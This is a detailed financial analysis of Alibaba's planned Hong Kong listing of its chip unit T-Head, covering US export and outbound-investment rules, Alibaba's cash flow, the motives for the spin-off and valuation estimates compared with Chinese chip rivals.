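On 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive told investors that new rules on exporting computing power would affect the company's products and services the following year and that its supply chain was uncertain. After a preliminary assessment, Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building computing capacity, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes the target at issue as data centers able to draw 20 gigawatts of electricity by 2032.

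Wu was almost certainly referring mainly to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day. He also mentioned policy changes in several regions, so other countries' measures may have contributed.

Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent computing power that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or owned by one that is.

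Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, in one data center or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a large model. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will review applications case by case and is accepting comments until 19 January, so it could still change the rule.

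The license requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products. Alibaba's shopping sites could therefore keep some of their foreign computing power, but training and running Qwen would not normally qualify for the exemption. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computing power it rents abroad, so outsiders can't estimate how much it could lose.

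Wu gave a target of 30% to 45% for cloud revenue growth in the financial year that starts in April 2027. The cloud segment grew 53% in the September quarter, so even the top of the range would be a slowdown. Rao linked the target to the new rules and uncertain supply. Yicai Global wrote that the target "remains" at that level, which suggests Alibaba had set it earlier.

Wu was more optimistic about Chinese chips. He said domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected" and T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. He also said Alibaba was already training its next generation of Qwen on its own chips and expected those chips to fully support the largest training jobs by the first quarter of 2027.

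Alibaba could cut its planned accelerator purchases and still buy more from T-Head. In a hypothetical example, if Alibaba cut its annual purchases from 1 million accelerators to 700,000 while T-Head's share rose from 30% to 80%, T-Head's sales to Alibaba would grow from 300,000 to 560,000.

### Do export controls help or hurt T-Head?

Export rules help T-Head find customers. Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, described T-Head's market as one that Nvidia "can no longer fully serve". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has already shrunk, and the November rule should push more demand back to China as companies lose access to rented chips. Even customers who would prefer Nvidia may have to use Zhenwu chips.

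But T-Head's share has hardly changed, while its main Chinese rivals have gained. If demand had been the main limit, T-Head should have gained too. A shortage of wafers or memory would explain why it didn't, but so would a pause while it switched from the 810E to the M890, or customers preferring Huawei. Nvidia's weakness has therefore more clearly helped Chinese chip designers as a group than T-Head.

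The export controls make it harder for T-Head to get its chips made. Without them, it could order dies from TSMC, where a far larger share of the dies on each wafer would work, and buy current HBM from South Korea. But it would also have to compete with Nvidia's best chips, so it might have fewer customers even with better products. Its Chinese rivals face the same restrictions, which limits the damage to T-Head's position at home but means they all compete for the same scarce suppliers.

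Alibaba's plan for allocating T-Head's chips suggests that supply is still tight. Wu said the flagship chips would go first to Alibaba's model development and a few close partners, while Alibaba would also buy other companies' chips for inference. He expects cloud growth to return to more than 50% only in the second half of 2028, as the use of domestic computing power rises, so he seems to expect the shortage to ease gradually over the next two years.

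There are also signs that supply is improving. According to 赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, T-Head has brought the V900's mass production forward by two quarters, and Wu said in September that annual shipments of its AI chips would rise substantially. T-Head probably wouldn't have moved the date unless it expected to get wafers and memory in time. But the new date and the increase in shipments are still plans, and mass production can begin at a low volume. The number of V900s delivered by mid-2027 would be much better evidence.

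### Could money from the IPO increase supply?

Money from the listing could help in some ways. T-Head could pay suppliers in advance, commit to larger orders, stockpile memory or finance new packaging lines. It could also pay for a second version of a chip, designed for another foundry's process, to reduce its dependence on one supplier. Long-term commitments would be particularly useful at SMIC, where they count for more than a high price.

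Spending more wouldn't get SMIC an EUV machine or secure an American license for HBM. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, has the same problem when buying chips. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that he wouldn't mind paying twice as much for Huawei's accelerators and that capacity was the only bottleneck.

T-Head also has a rich parent. Alibaba's capital expenditure was about $7.5 billion in the September quarter, so the $2 billion to $3 billion that IFR's sources expect T-Head to raise would cover roughly one month of that spending. If a large prepayment were enough to secure more wafers or memory, Alibaba could have made it without a listing. Money raised in 2027 would also take time to increase supply, because T-Head would first have to reach agreements with suppliers, which might need to install new equipment before they could deliver more.

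## Why would Alibaba sell part of T-Head now?

Alibaba says a listing would help investors value T-Head, attract people who want to invest only in chips, let T-Head raise its own money and improve its standing with customers and suppliers. It could achieve most of these aims at least partly without a listing. Alibaba is spending far more cash than its businesses bring in, but an offering of the reported size would cover only a small part of the gap. The money would matter much more to T-Head. Alibaba may also want to use T-Head shares to keep engineers, or to sell while investors are keen on Chinese chipmakers, though it has given neither as a reason.

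### The stated reasons

Alibaba's notice of 10 November describes these benefits:

| Stated benefit | Does it need a listing? |
|---|---|
| Investors can value T-Head and the rest of Alibaba separately | Partly. Alibaba could publish T-Head's results itself, but only trading produces a regular market price |
| Investors can buy a chip business on its own | Yes for the general public, but a few large investors could buy shares privately |
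| T-Head can sell shares, issue bonds and get bank credit in its own name | Yes for public share sales, no for bonds and loans |
| T-Head has a more independent profile with customers, suppliers and partners | No, although a listing brings public accounts and outside rules |

Alibaba merged T-Head into the cloud segment of its accounts, a change it announced 22 days before T-Head applied to list. In its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Alibaba said the merger would strengthen the computing side of its AI business. Reporting T-Head as a separate segment would have made it much easier to value. Either a separate valuation wasn't urgent, or Alibaba expected T-Head's prospectus to provide the missing figures.

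A market price for T-Head would also help investors value the rest of Alibaba, because they could subtract the value of Alibaba's stake from Alibaba's total market value. But investors often value a parent company at less than the sum of its parts, a gap known as a holding company discount. A high price for T-Head might therefore add less to Alibaba's market value than the stake is worth.

The argument about dedicated investors is stronger. E-commerce brought in more than 70% of Alibaba's revenue in the September quarter, so buying Alibaba shares is an indirect way to invest in chips. Some funds buy only semiconductor companies, so they can't hold Alibaba.

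T-Head could borrow without a listing, as other unlisted companies do through bank loans and bonds, and could probably do so cheaply if Alibaba guaranteed the debt. A listing would make it easier to borrow without that guarantee, because lenders could study T-Head's published accounts and the money from new shareholders would absorb losses before lenders lost anything. T-Head could also sell more shares later without starting a new listing process. According to Yicai Global, Alibaba believes this financing would let it use its own resources more efficiently.

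Suppliers already know that Alibaba owns T-Head, and a foundry worried about payment would probably find Alibaba's backing more reassuring than a listing. Suppliers might still take T-Head more seriously if they could see its accounts.

### Alibaba's spending and cash

Alibaba's free cash flow turned sharply negative as it built data centers. The company makes some adjustments of its own to this figure, so the columns below don't add up exactly.

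| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20.7 billion yuan | 38.7 billion | −18.8 billion |
| September 2025 | about 10.1 billion | about 31.5 billion | −21.8 billion |
| June 2026 | 22.9 billion | 67.7 billion | −44.7 billion |
| September 2026 | 15.7 billion | 50.5 billion | −34.5 billion |

The figures for June come from Alibaba's results, and those for September 2026 come from Yicai. The free cash outflow for September 2025 comes from *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网). The other two figures for that quarter follow from the growth rates Alibaba gave a year later.

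Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter was more than three times its cash from operations. The company said its free cash flow worsened mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure. Smaller losses in its instant-delivery business and advance payments from cloud customers offset part of the decline.

In the year to March 2025, Alibaba had a free cash inflow of 73.9 billion yuan. The next year it had an outflow of 46.6 billion, according to its annual results. In the six months after that, the outflow reached 79.1 billion.

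In 2025, Alibaba announced that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter, well below what it spent in either of the two latest quarters. But its spending is uneven. Capital expenditure in the June quarter was more than double the previous quarter's, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*. In November 2025, management suggested that 380 billion might be "on the low side", according to an automated summary of the earnings call by MarketBeat (2025). A year later, Wu said the new rules on computing power might lead Alibaba to invest less overall.

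Alibaba has already sold its own shares to pay for this spending. On 23 August it announced a placing of HK$80 billion in new shares and said it would put all the net proceeds into AI. It sold 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each, according to TechNode's *Alibaba raises HK$80 billion through a share placement to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). The sale raised about $10.2 billion, or roughly 68 billion yuan, which would cover two quarters of free cash outflow at the September rate.

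### When does Alibaba expect to stop burning cash?

Wu expects Alibaba's spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. He forecast that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028 as T-Head's supply grows, 饶 reported. He must have meant free cash flow, since Alibaba's operations already bring in cash. The chief financial officer, Toby Xu, said only that Alibaba would try to make it positive as early as possible.

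More T-Head chips could improve cash flow by giving Alibaba Cloud more computing power to rent out and by costing the group less than chips from other companies. In a made-up example, Alibaba needs 200,000 accelerators. Buying them from other companies at 60,000 yuan each would cost 12 billion yuan. Having T-Head get equivalent chips made at 25,000 yuan each would cost 5 billion, saving 7 billion before design costs.

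The forecast depends on T-Head getting enough wafers and memory, and on customers continuing to pay for the extra capacity. Wu has said Alibaba expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years. If that proves too optimistic, free cash flow could stay negative for longer even if T-Head supplies enough chips.

Alibaba could probably get through this period without selling any of T-Head. Free cash outflow over the seven quarters to June 2028 would total about 241 billion yuan at the September quarter's rate, or about 313 billion at the June quarter's rate. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, before the August placing. This comparison excludes debt repayments, dividends and acquisitions, and Wu expects spending to rise, so the margin could be much smaller. But Alibaba could borrow or sell more of its own shares.

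### Who receives the money?

The money goes to T-Head if it issues new shares, and to Alibaba if Alibaba sells existing ones. In the example below, T-Head starts with 100 shares, all owned by Alibaba and worth 100 yuan each. The example ignores fees and taxes.

| | T-Head issues 15 new shares | Alibaba sells 13 existing shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for T-Head | 1,500 yuan | None |
| Cash for Alibaba | None | 1,300 yuan |
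| Alibaba's stake afterwards | 100 of 115 shares (87%) | 87 of 100 shares (87%) |
| Value of Alibaba's stake | 10,000 yuan | 8,700 yuan |
| Value of stake plus Alibaba's new cash | 10,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |

Alibaba's stake falls to 87% either way, and selling the shares at a fair price doesn't change Alibaba's wealth. Alibaba gains only if investors pay more than the shares are worth to it, or if T-Head uses the money and its new status as a listed company to become more valuable.

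If T-Head issues new shares, as seems likely, Alibaba couldn't simply take the proceeds to pay for data centers. If T-Head paid them out as a dividend, outside shareholders would get their portion, and a loan to Alibaba would be a connected transaction. Alibaba would benefit mainly by having to put less of its own money into T-Head.

Alibaba's consolidated accounts could give a different impression, because they include all of T-Head's cash as long as Alibaba controls the company, even if outsiders own part of it. The offering would therefore increase Alibaba's reported cash, but not its free cash flow, which excludes money from selling shares. Alibaba also wouldn't record a profit in its income statement, because it uses American accounting rules, which don't allow one when a company sells part of a subsidiary but keeps control.

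### How much difference would the money make?

If T-Head raises the $2 billion to $3 billion that IFR's sources expect, the offering would be small for Alibaba:

| Comparison | Amount | What $2–3 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in the September quarter | $7.5 billion | 27–40% |
| Free cash outflow in the September quarter | about $5.1 billion | 39–58% |
| August share placing | $10.2 billion | 20–29% |
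| Cash and liquid investments at the end of June | $69.9 billion | 3–4% |

The August placing also suggests how Alibaba raises money when it wants it soon. Alibaba announced the sale on a Sunday and expected to complete it the following Wednesday. If T-Head lists in 2027, the process will have taken well over a year from the first press reports, and on IFR's figures it would raise less than a third as much as the placing. A shortage of cash is therefore a poor explanation for the spin-off.

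The same amount would make a big difference to T-Head. It equals roughly 13 to 20 billion yuan, more than the 10 billion yuan in annual revenue that Wu reportedly cited in March. A 2027 listing would bring in the money while T-Head is increasing production of the V900 and designing its successor, and T-Head would not have to compete with Alibaba's other projects for it.

### Employee shares

Alibaba may want to give T-Head's engineers a more direct interest in the unit's success. In the plan Bloomberg reported in January, employee ownership came before the listing, according to GMT Eight's *Alibaba's New Frontier* (2026).

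Alibaba already pays staff partly in its own shares. These awards cost the group almost 3 billion yuan in the June quarter. But Alibaba's share price depends mostly on businesses that a chip engineer can't influence. If T-Head made up 5% of Alibaba's value and doubled in value while nothing else changed, Alibaba's shares would rise by 5%, while shares in T-Head itself would rise by 100%. A listed rival can offer engineers shares whose price depends more directly on their work.

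The CFA Institute (2024), a professional body for investment managers, described this as a general advantage of Hong Kong spin-offs, arguing that shares in the subsidiary motivate managers and employees to perform better. A listing makes the shares more attractive because employees can see what they are worth and eventually sell them. Without a listing, Alibaba could still give engineers shares and regularly offer to buy them back, but it would have to set the price itself.

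The evidence for this motive is weak. Alibaba still owned all of T-Head on 10 November, and the notice doesn't mention employees among the reasons for the spin-off. A listing could also make it easier for engineers to leave, since they could sell their shares and use the money to start their own companies. Employers usually reduce this risk by handing over shares over several years.

### Would rivals buy from a listed T-Head?

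Some of China's largest potential buyers of accelerators compete with Alibaba. Rival cloud companies might worry that T-Head would tell Alibaba how many chips they had ordered, or supply Alibaba first in a shortage. Alibaba says it wants to give T-Head a more independent profile, perhaps partly to reassure these customers, though the notice doesn't say so.

A listing would help somewhat. T-Head would have to pass the exchange's independence tests and publish its main dealings with Alibaba, so customers could see the size and terms of those dealings.

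But Alibaba would still control T-Head and could choose most of its directors. Wu's plan to reserve the first flagship chips for Alibaba's own models and a few close partners would worry a competitor whether or not T-Head is listed. A competitor that rents the chips through Alibaba Cloud also becomes Alibaba's customer. Selling chips directly to rivals, with guaranteed deliveries, would probably do more to win them over than listing T-Head.

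At least one competitor's model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, already runs on M890 servers in Alibaba Cloud, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 in *阿里巴巴加速拆分平頭哥半導體 擬赴香港獨立上市* (2026). This is weak evidence that rivals trust T-Head, because Alibaba has invested in Moonshot. Alibaba may also be offering the model to its cloud customers, in which case Moonshot didn't choose the chips.

### A good time to sell chip shares

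Caixin Global wrote in January that American restrictions on Nvidia have created a "listing window" for Chinese chipmakers. Investors have been willing to pay high prices for these companies' shares.

A high price lets T-Head raise the same amount while giving up less of the company. If it needs 15 billion yuan and investors value it at 100 billion before the offering, the new shareholders get 15 of 115 billion, or 13%. At a value of 200 billion, they get 15 of 215 billion, or 7%. Selling T-Head shares could also be cheaper for Alibaba than another sale of its own shares. Investors who buy Alibaba shares are also buying into its slow-growing Chinese e-commerce business. If they would pay a higher price relative to profits for a chip company alone, Alibaba could raise the same amount by giving up less.

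This motive would explain the timing better than any of the stated reasons, which were just as valid several years ago. Baidu's decision to list Kunlunxin fits it too. But 2026 was also when T-Head's chips reached mass production and gained hundreds of outside customers, and before then the unit would have had much less to show investors. The two explanations are hard to separate because good results and high share prices both make a listing more attractive.

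### What would Alibaba give up?

Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its new AI chips after 2027, so selling part of the unit has drawbacks that selling part of a side business wouldn't.

Outside shareholders would get part of the profit T-Head makes from Alibaba. If T-Head produced 200,000 chips for 25,000 yuan each and sold them to Alibaba Cloud for 40,000 each, it would make 3 billion yuan before design costs. Today, all of that would belong to Alibaba. If outsiders owned 13% of T-Head, their share would be 390 million yuan. They would have paid for that share of the profit when they bought their stock, so Alibaba would lose out only if it had sold the stock too cheaply. If T-Head becomes as important as Wu expects, a sale in 2027 could prove too early.

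The owners could also disagree about what T-Head should do:

- **Prices.** Alibaba Cloud wants cheap chips, while T-Head's outside shareholders want T-Head to charge as much as other customers would pay.
- **Scarce chips.** Alibaba may want the whole supply of a new model for Qwen. T-Head might earn more by selling some of it to others, and would depend less on one customer.
- **Design.** Alibaba could ask for features that suit its own models and data centers, even if they make the chip harder to sell elsewhere.
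- **Spending.** Alibaba might accept years of losses at T-Head to secure its supply of chips. Outside shareholders have no such reason to be patient.

While Alibaba owns all of T-Head, it can settle these questions as it likes. After a listing, large transactions between the two companies would normally need the approval of T-Head's other shareholders. However, the exchange commonly lets a newly listed company carry on with the supply agreements described in its prospectus for up to three years without a shareholder vote. After that, the other shareholders could reject the renewal of a large agreement with Alibaba, even if they owned only 13% of T-Head.

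## What might T-Head be worth, and who may buy the shares?

Published estimates of T-Head's value range from $20 billion to $62 billion. They are rough, because T-Head has published no accounts. If T-Head sold about a tenth of its shares, the reported offering of $2 billion to $3 billion would value it at $20 billion to $30 billion. Investors in Hong Kong and most other places should be able to buy shares in the offering. Americans may have to wait until the shares are trading, because US rules restrict investment in Chinese designers of advanced chips.

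### The published estimates

| Date | Source | Value of T-Head | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | JPMorgan | $25–62 billion | Rivals' ratios of value to revenue, applied to assumed 2026 revenue |
| 10 November 2026 | One unnamed professional investor | $20–30 billion | Not stated |
| Reported 11 November 2026 | Nomura | No separate figure | Counts T-Head as part of Alibaba Cloud, at about 8.5 times revenue |

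JPMorgan made the most widely quoted estimate of T-Head's value soon after the first reports of a listing. AASTOCKS, a Hong Kong financial information site, described the calculation as rough and the revenue assumptions as aggressive. The bank also thought T-Head was unlikely to list in 2026, because it first needed more outside orders and a clearer financial separation from Alibaba.

A company's price-to-sales multiple is its market value divided by its annual revenue. JPMorgan used a similar multiple that replaces market value with enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash. The Chinese financial site Hexun (和讯) put JPMorgan's range at about 18 to 44 times sales in *估值相差370亿美元，平头哥上市，市场到底在争论什么？* (2026). Both ends of that range imply revenue of about $1.4 billion, or 10 billion yuan. Alibaba's chief executive gave that revenue figure in March, two months after JPMorgan's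 estimate, so JPMorgan may have used different multiples, which would be lower if it assumed higher revenue.

The valuation range of $20 billion to $30 billion also has little support. 和讯 attributed it to most professional investors, but 东方财富网's *阿里拟分拆平头哥赴港上市 估值或在200亿至300亿美元* (2026) traced it to one person the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald had interviewed.

A comparison with Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, gives a much lower figure. Bloomberg's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who valued Kunlunxin at $3 billion or more in December 2025. T-Head shipped about 2.3 times as many accelerators as Kunlunxin that year, by IDC's count, so the same value per chip shipped would make T-Head worth about $7 billion. But Bloomberg's figure was a minimum, and it came before most of the winter's surge in Chinese chip shares.

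### What the size of the offering implies

The reports of a $2 billion to $3 billion offering in 2027 probably all come from IFR's article of 9 November. 杨 (2026), in *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO*, credited Reuters that afternoon. Two days later, the investment firm 盈科国际资本 repeated the figures in *传阿里平头哥秘密递交港交所 IPO 申请，国产 AI 芯片巨头要登陆港股* (2026), citing only market talk. Alibaba has not confirmed the amount or the year, and the later reports add no evidence beyond IFR's unnamed sources.

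An offering's size implies a value for the whole company once the share on sale is known:

value of the company = money raised ÷ share of the company sold

If T-Head raises $2.5 billion by issuing new shares that make up 10% of the enlarged company, it is worth $25 billion ($2.5 billion ÷ 0.10), including the new cash. Without that cash, it is worth $22.5 billion, which is also the value of the 90% that Alibaba keeps.

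| Money raised | 5% sold | 10% sold | 15% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $13.3 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion | $16.7 billion |
| $3 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |

Hong Kong's listing rules make the 5% column unlikely. Since August 2025, they have generally required a new applicant worth more than HK$30 billion (about $3.8 billion) to have at least 10% of its shares in public hands when it lists. Alibaba's holding doesn't count toward that 10%. Unless T-Head gets a waiver or brings in outside shareholders first, it will have to sell about 10% or more. Raising $2 billion to $3 billion would then imply a value of at most $20 billion to $30 billion.

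That is exactly the unnamed investor's range. The investor may have reached it by dividing the reported offering by 10%, in which case the two figures are not independent evidence. At $62 billion, the top of JPMorgan's range, a 10% stake would cost $6.2 billion, which doesn't fit the reported offering.

### How have rival chip designers fared?

Six Chinese AI chip designers are already listed. The market values below are from January 2026, when KrASIA surveyed the sector and Enflame was still preparing to list. "Shanghai" means the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

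| Company | Listed | Money raised | First-day rise | Value in January 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Shanghai, July 2020 | 2.6 billion yuan | about 230% | about 600 billion yuan | 4.6 billion yuan (nine months of 2025) |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | about 425% | about 300 billion yuan | 780 million yuan (nine months of 2025) |
| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | about 690% | over 240 billion yuan | 1.24 billion yuan (nine months of 2025) |
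| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | about 76% | over 70 billion yuan | 58.9 million yuan (first half of 2025) |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | about 8% | about 40 billion yuan | 324 million yuan (first half of 2025) |
| Enflame | Shanghai, September 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not yet listed | Not known |

KrASIA gave Cambricon's 4.6 billion yuan as revenue for the first half of 2025, but Cambricon reported that amount for the first nine months.

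The first-day rises show how far shares can trade from their offer price. Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan by selling new shares that were worth about 42 billion at the end of their first day. The two Hong Kong listings rose much less, so their offer prices were closer to what traders would pay. After a day of trading, T-Head could likewise be worth much more or less than its offer price implied.

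If the revenue in the table is scaled up to a full year, Iluvatar CoreX was valued in January at about 60 times its annual revenue, Cambricon at 100 times, MetaX at 145 and Moore Threads at 290. Biren was valued at almost 600 times, mainly because it sold so little in the half-year. Chip designers often deliver large orders late in the year, so these multiples are probably too high.

和讯 reported that Cambricon's price-to-sales multiple had fallen to between 40 and 50 by November. The multiple can fall without a drop in the share price if sales grow. If Cambricon were still worth 600 billion yuan, for example, annual revenue of about 13 billion yuan would bring the multiple down to about 45.

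Investors were still willing to pay high prices for new listings in the autumn. Enflame's offer price in September valued the company at about 61.8 times its 2025 sales. Hygon, a larger Shanghai-listed company that mainly sells high-end processors, traded at about 22 times sales in November. Hygon's profits are steadier than those of most AI chip designers, but its share price still includes a premium for replacing foreign chips.

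### Working out a value from sales

The price-to-sales method estimates a company's value by multiplying its annual revenue by the ratio of market value to revenue at similar companies. It is commonly used for young technology companies, whose profits are often small or negative.

The next table uses three multiples. The low one is Nomura's 8.5 for Alibaba Cloud including T-Head, the middle one is Hygon's 22, and the high one is 45, the middle of Cambricon's recent range. The 10 billion yuan row is close to the figure Alibaba's chief executive gave in March. The other two rows are assumptions. The values use an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

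| Annual revenue | 8.5 times | 22 times | 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion yuan | $6 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion |
| 10 billion yuan | $13 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion |
| 20 billion yuan | $25 billion | $66 billion | $134 billion |

The highest valuation of T-Head is 21 times the lowest. With revenue of 10 billion yuan, a valuation of $25 billion would be about 17 times revenue, a lower multiple than Hygon's. The same valuation would be 34 times revenue if revenue were only 5 billion yuan.

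The multiples also use revenue from different periods. Enflame's uses 2025 revenue, Hygon's uses the latest 12 months, and JPMorgan used a forecast for 2026. If T-Head's revenue doubled from 10 billion to 20 billion yuan in a year, a valuation of 400 billion yuan would be 40 times the old revenue but only 20 times the new. Comparing a multiple of T-Head's forecast revenue with a multiple of a rival's past revenue would therefore make T-Head look cheaper than it is.

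The method also ignores profit. At 17 times sales, T-Head would be valued at 68 times its annual profit if it kept 25% of its revenue as profit, and 170 times if it kept 10%. T-Head's profit margin isn't known. Zhang Yi of the consultancy iiMedia told Securities Daily that T-Head's profitability and valuation won't be clear until the prospectus is published.

### Does T-Head deserve a higher multiple than its rivals?

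T-Head's size supports a high multiple. If its revenue really is around 10 billion yuan, it sells far more than Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren or Iluvatar CoreX did in 2025. It also makes processors, storage controllers and network chips. Alibaba expects to buy most of its new AI chips from T-Head after 2027, while smaller rivals have to compete for each large order.

That reliance on Alibaba is also the main argument for a low multiple. T-Head's revenue depends partly on a price that Alibaba can set, whereas Cambricon and Hygon sell mostly to outside customers, who choose the chips and negotiate the price. Suppose 9 billion of T-Head's 10 billion yuan in revenue came from Alibaba. If Alibaba agreed to pay 10% more per chip for the same number of chips, T-Head's revenue would rise by 900 million yuan. At 17 times sales, that would add more than 15 billion yuan, or $2.3 billion, to its estimated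 value.

Investors may therefore apply a lower multiple to sales within the group. Nomura values T-Head together with Alibaba Cloud because too little is known about the unit, according to 和讯. Combining the two removes T-Head's sales to Alibaba Cloud, so Nomura's multiple of 8.5 was not meant for those sales. The table applies it to T-Head's own revenue only as an illustration.

A prospectus could reduce this discount even if it showed that T-Head depends heavily on Alibaba, because investors can't yet weigh T-Head's sales to Alibaba against its outside orders. They can do this for Kunlunxin, which got 61.5% of its 2025 revenue from Baidu and whose outside orders include purchases of more than 1 billion yuan by the phone company China Mobile.

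The choice of exchange may also matter. Investors in Shanghai have valued some chip designers very highly, while American and other foreign investors have more alternatives in Hong Kong. In January, Iluvatar CoreX's multiple in Hong Kong was less than half of MetaX's in Shanghai. But Biren, also listed in Hong Kong, had the highest multiple of all, so the January prices don't show a consistent discount in Hong Kong.

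### Why might Alibaba's shares not rise by the value of its stake?

Alibaba's shareholders already own all of T-Head through Alibaba. The listing sets a market price for the unit but doesn't give them a new asset, so Alibaba's share price should change only to the extent that T-Head's price differs from what investors had assumed.

At the August placing price of HK$112.70, Alibaba's nearly 20 billion shares were worth about $280 billion. If investors already counted T-Head as worth $20 billion, and the offering valued Alibaba's remaining stake at $22.5 billion, the unexpected gain would be $2.5 billion, or less than 1% of Alibaba's value. If they had assumed $30 billion, the same offering would be a disappointment.

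Investors seem to have priced in some value from the listing as early as January. Alibaba's New York shares rose 5% on the day of the first report, when the company was worth $423 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *T-Head is a chip maker*. That rise comes to about $20 billion, which is most of JPMorgan's low estimate for the whole of T-Head. Other news could have contributed to it, though, and one day's move is weak evidence of what investors thought T-Head was worth.

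Changes elsewhere in Alibaba can also outweigh any change at T-Head. On 19 November, the South Korean news service Newspim reported that Alibaba's shares had fallen for ten straight days as the United States tightened its rules on AI chips. The decline began before the spin-off announcement and continued after it. If Alibaba is worth $280 billion and T-Head is worth $25 billion, a 9% fall in Alibaba's shares erases about as much value as all of T-Head.

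T-Head's own market value will also need some caution, because it counts every share at the latest price even though only about a tenth may be available to trade. Strong demand for that tenth could raise the value of Alibaba's whole stake on paper, but Alibaba couldn't sell a large part of it at the same price.

### Who may buy the shares?

| Investor | In the offering | After trading starts |
|---|---|---|
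| The public in Hong Kong | Yes, through the public offering | Yes |
| Institutions outside the mainland and the US | Yes, through the placing | Yes |
| Individuals in mainland China | Generally no | Yes, if T-Head joins Stock Connect |
| Mainland institutions | Some, through approved overseas investment quotas | Yes, through quotas or Stock Connect |
| Alibaba's shareholders | Only on the same terms as others | Yes, where their local rules allow |
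| Americans | Doubtful | Yes, under the rules of early December 2026 |

Stock Connect lets mainland investors trade eligible Hong Kong shares through mainland exchanges. It doesn't cover new offerings, and the exchanges decide which shares are eligible. For a company like T-Head, eligibility normally depends on joining a broad Hong Kong share index. T-Head should be large enough to join at any of the published valuations, so mainland demand could affect its price within months of the listing.

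Large investors can also join as cornerstone investors, who promise before the offering opens to buy a fixed amount at the final price in return for a guaranteed allocation. The prospectus names them, and a well-known name can encourage other buyers. Cornerstone investors normally have to keep their shares for six months. If they took half of a $2.5 billion offering, only about $1.25 billion of shares, or 5% of the company, could change hands on the first day.

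### Would American rules let US investors buy?

The United States restricts some investment in Chinese technology as well as exports to China. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, has been in force since 2 January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, including Hong Kong, to companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. US companies must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments.

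The rule covers purchases of shares in Chinese companies that design chips, and treats them in two ways:

- **Banned.** US investors may not buy into a company that designs chips at or above the performance limits in American export controls.
- **Reported.** If the company designs only less advanced chips, US investors may buy but must notify the Treasury, generally within 30 days of completing the purchase.

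T-Head almost certainly falls under the ban. The rule covers chips that meet or exceed the main export-control limit, and the M890 does so on either reading of its published speed. The V900 should be well above the limit. Even if both chips fell below the limits, US investors would have to report their purchases because T-Head is a Chinese chip designer, unless an exception applied.

The most important exception is for publicly traded securities. US investors may buy shares that trade on an exchange in any country, if the purchase gives them no more than the usual protections for small shareholders. An investor who also got the right to appoint a director would normally lose the exception. This is why Americans can own Alibaba's shares, and through them an interest in T-Head.

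Shares sold in an IPO are harder to classify. In Hong Kong, investors commit to buying before the first day of trading and receive their shares before the market opens. On a strict reading, the shares aren't publicly traded when the investor acquires them, so the exception doesn't apply and the purchase is banned. A looser reading would treat the offering and the start of trading as one event and allow the purchase. The banks could avoid the problem by refusing all American orders. T-Head's prospectus should explain which reading its lawyers have adopted and whether the banks will accept those orders.

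Waiting for trading to start could be expensive for American funds. If T-Head's shares rose 76% on their first day, as Biren's did, a fund that bought at the close would pay $17.6 million for shares that cost investors in the offering $10 million. If the shares fell, the fund would pay less than those investors. American funds' absence from the offering could also reduce demand, since they are among the world's largest buyers of technology shares.

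US securities law is a separate obstacle because Alibaba wants to avoid registering an offering with the SEC. Companies can sell to large American institutions without registering, but the outbound investment rule would still apply.

### Could the rules change before T-Head lists?

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, gives the Treasury's program a basis in legislation and widens the technologies it covers. It requires the Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days, or by mid-March 2027. No final version was known in early December 2026, and the existing rule stays in force until the new one replaces it.

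The act keeps an exception for publicly traded securities, so Americans will probably still be able to buy T-Head's shares once they trade. The new regulations could settle how IPO shares are treated. If T-Head lists in 2027, as IFR's sources expect, its banks may have to design the offering before they know the final terms of the regulations.

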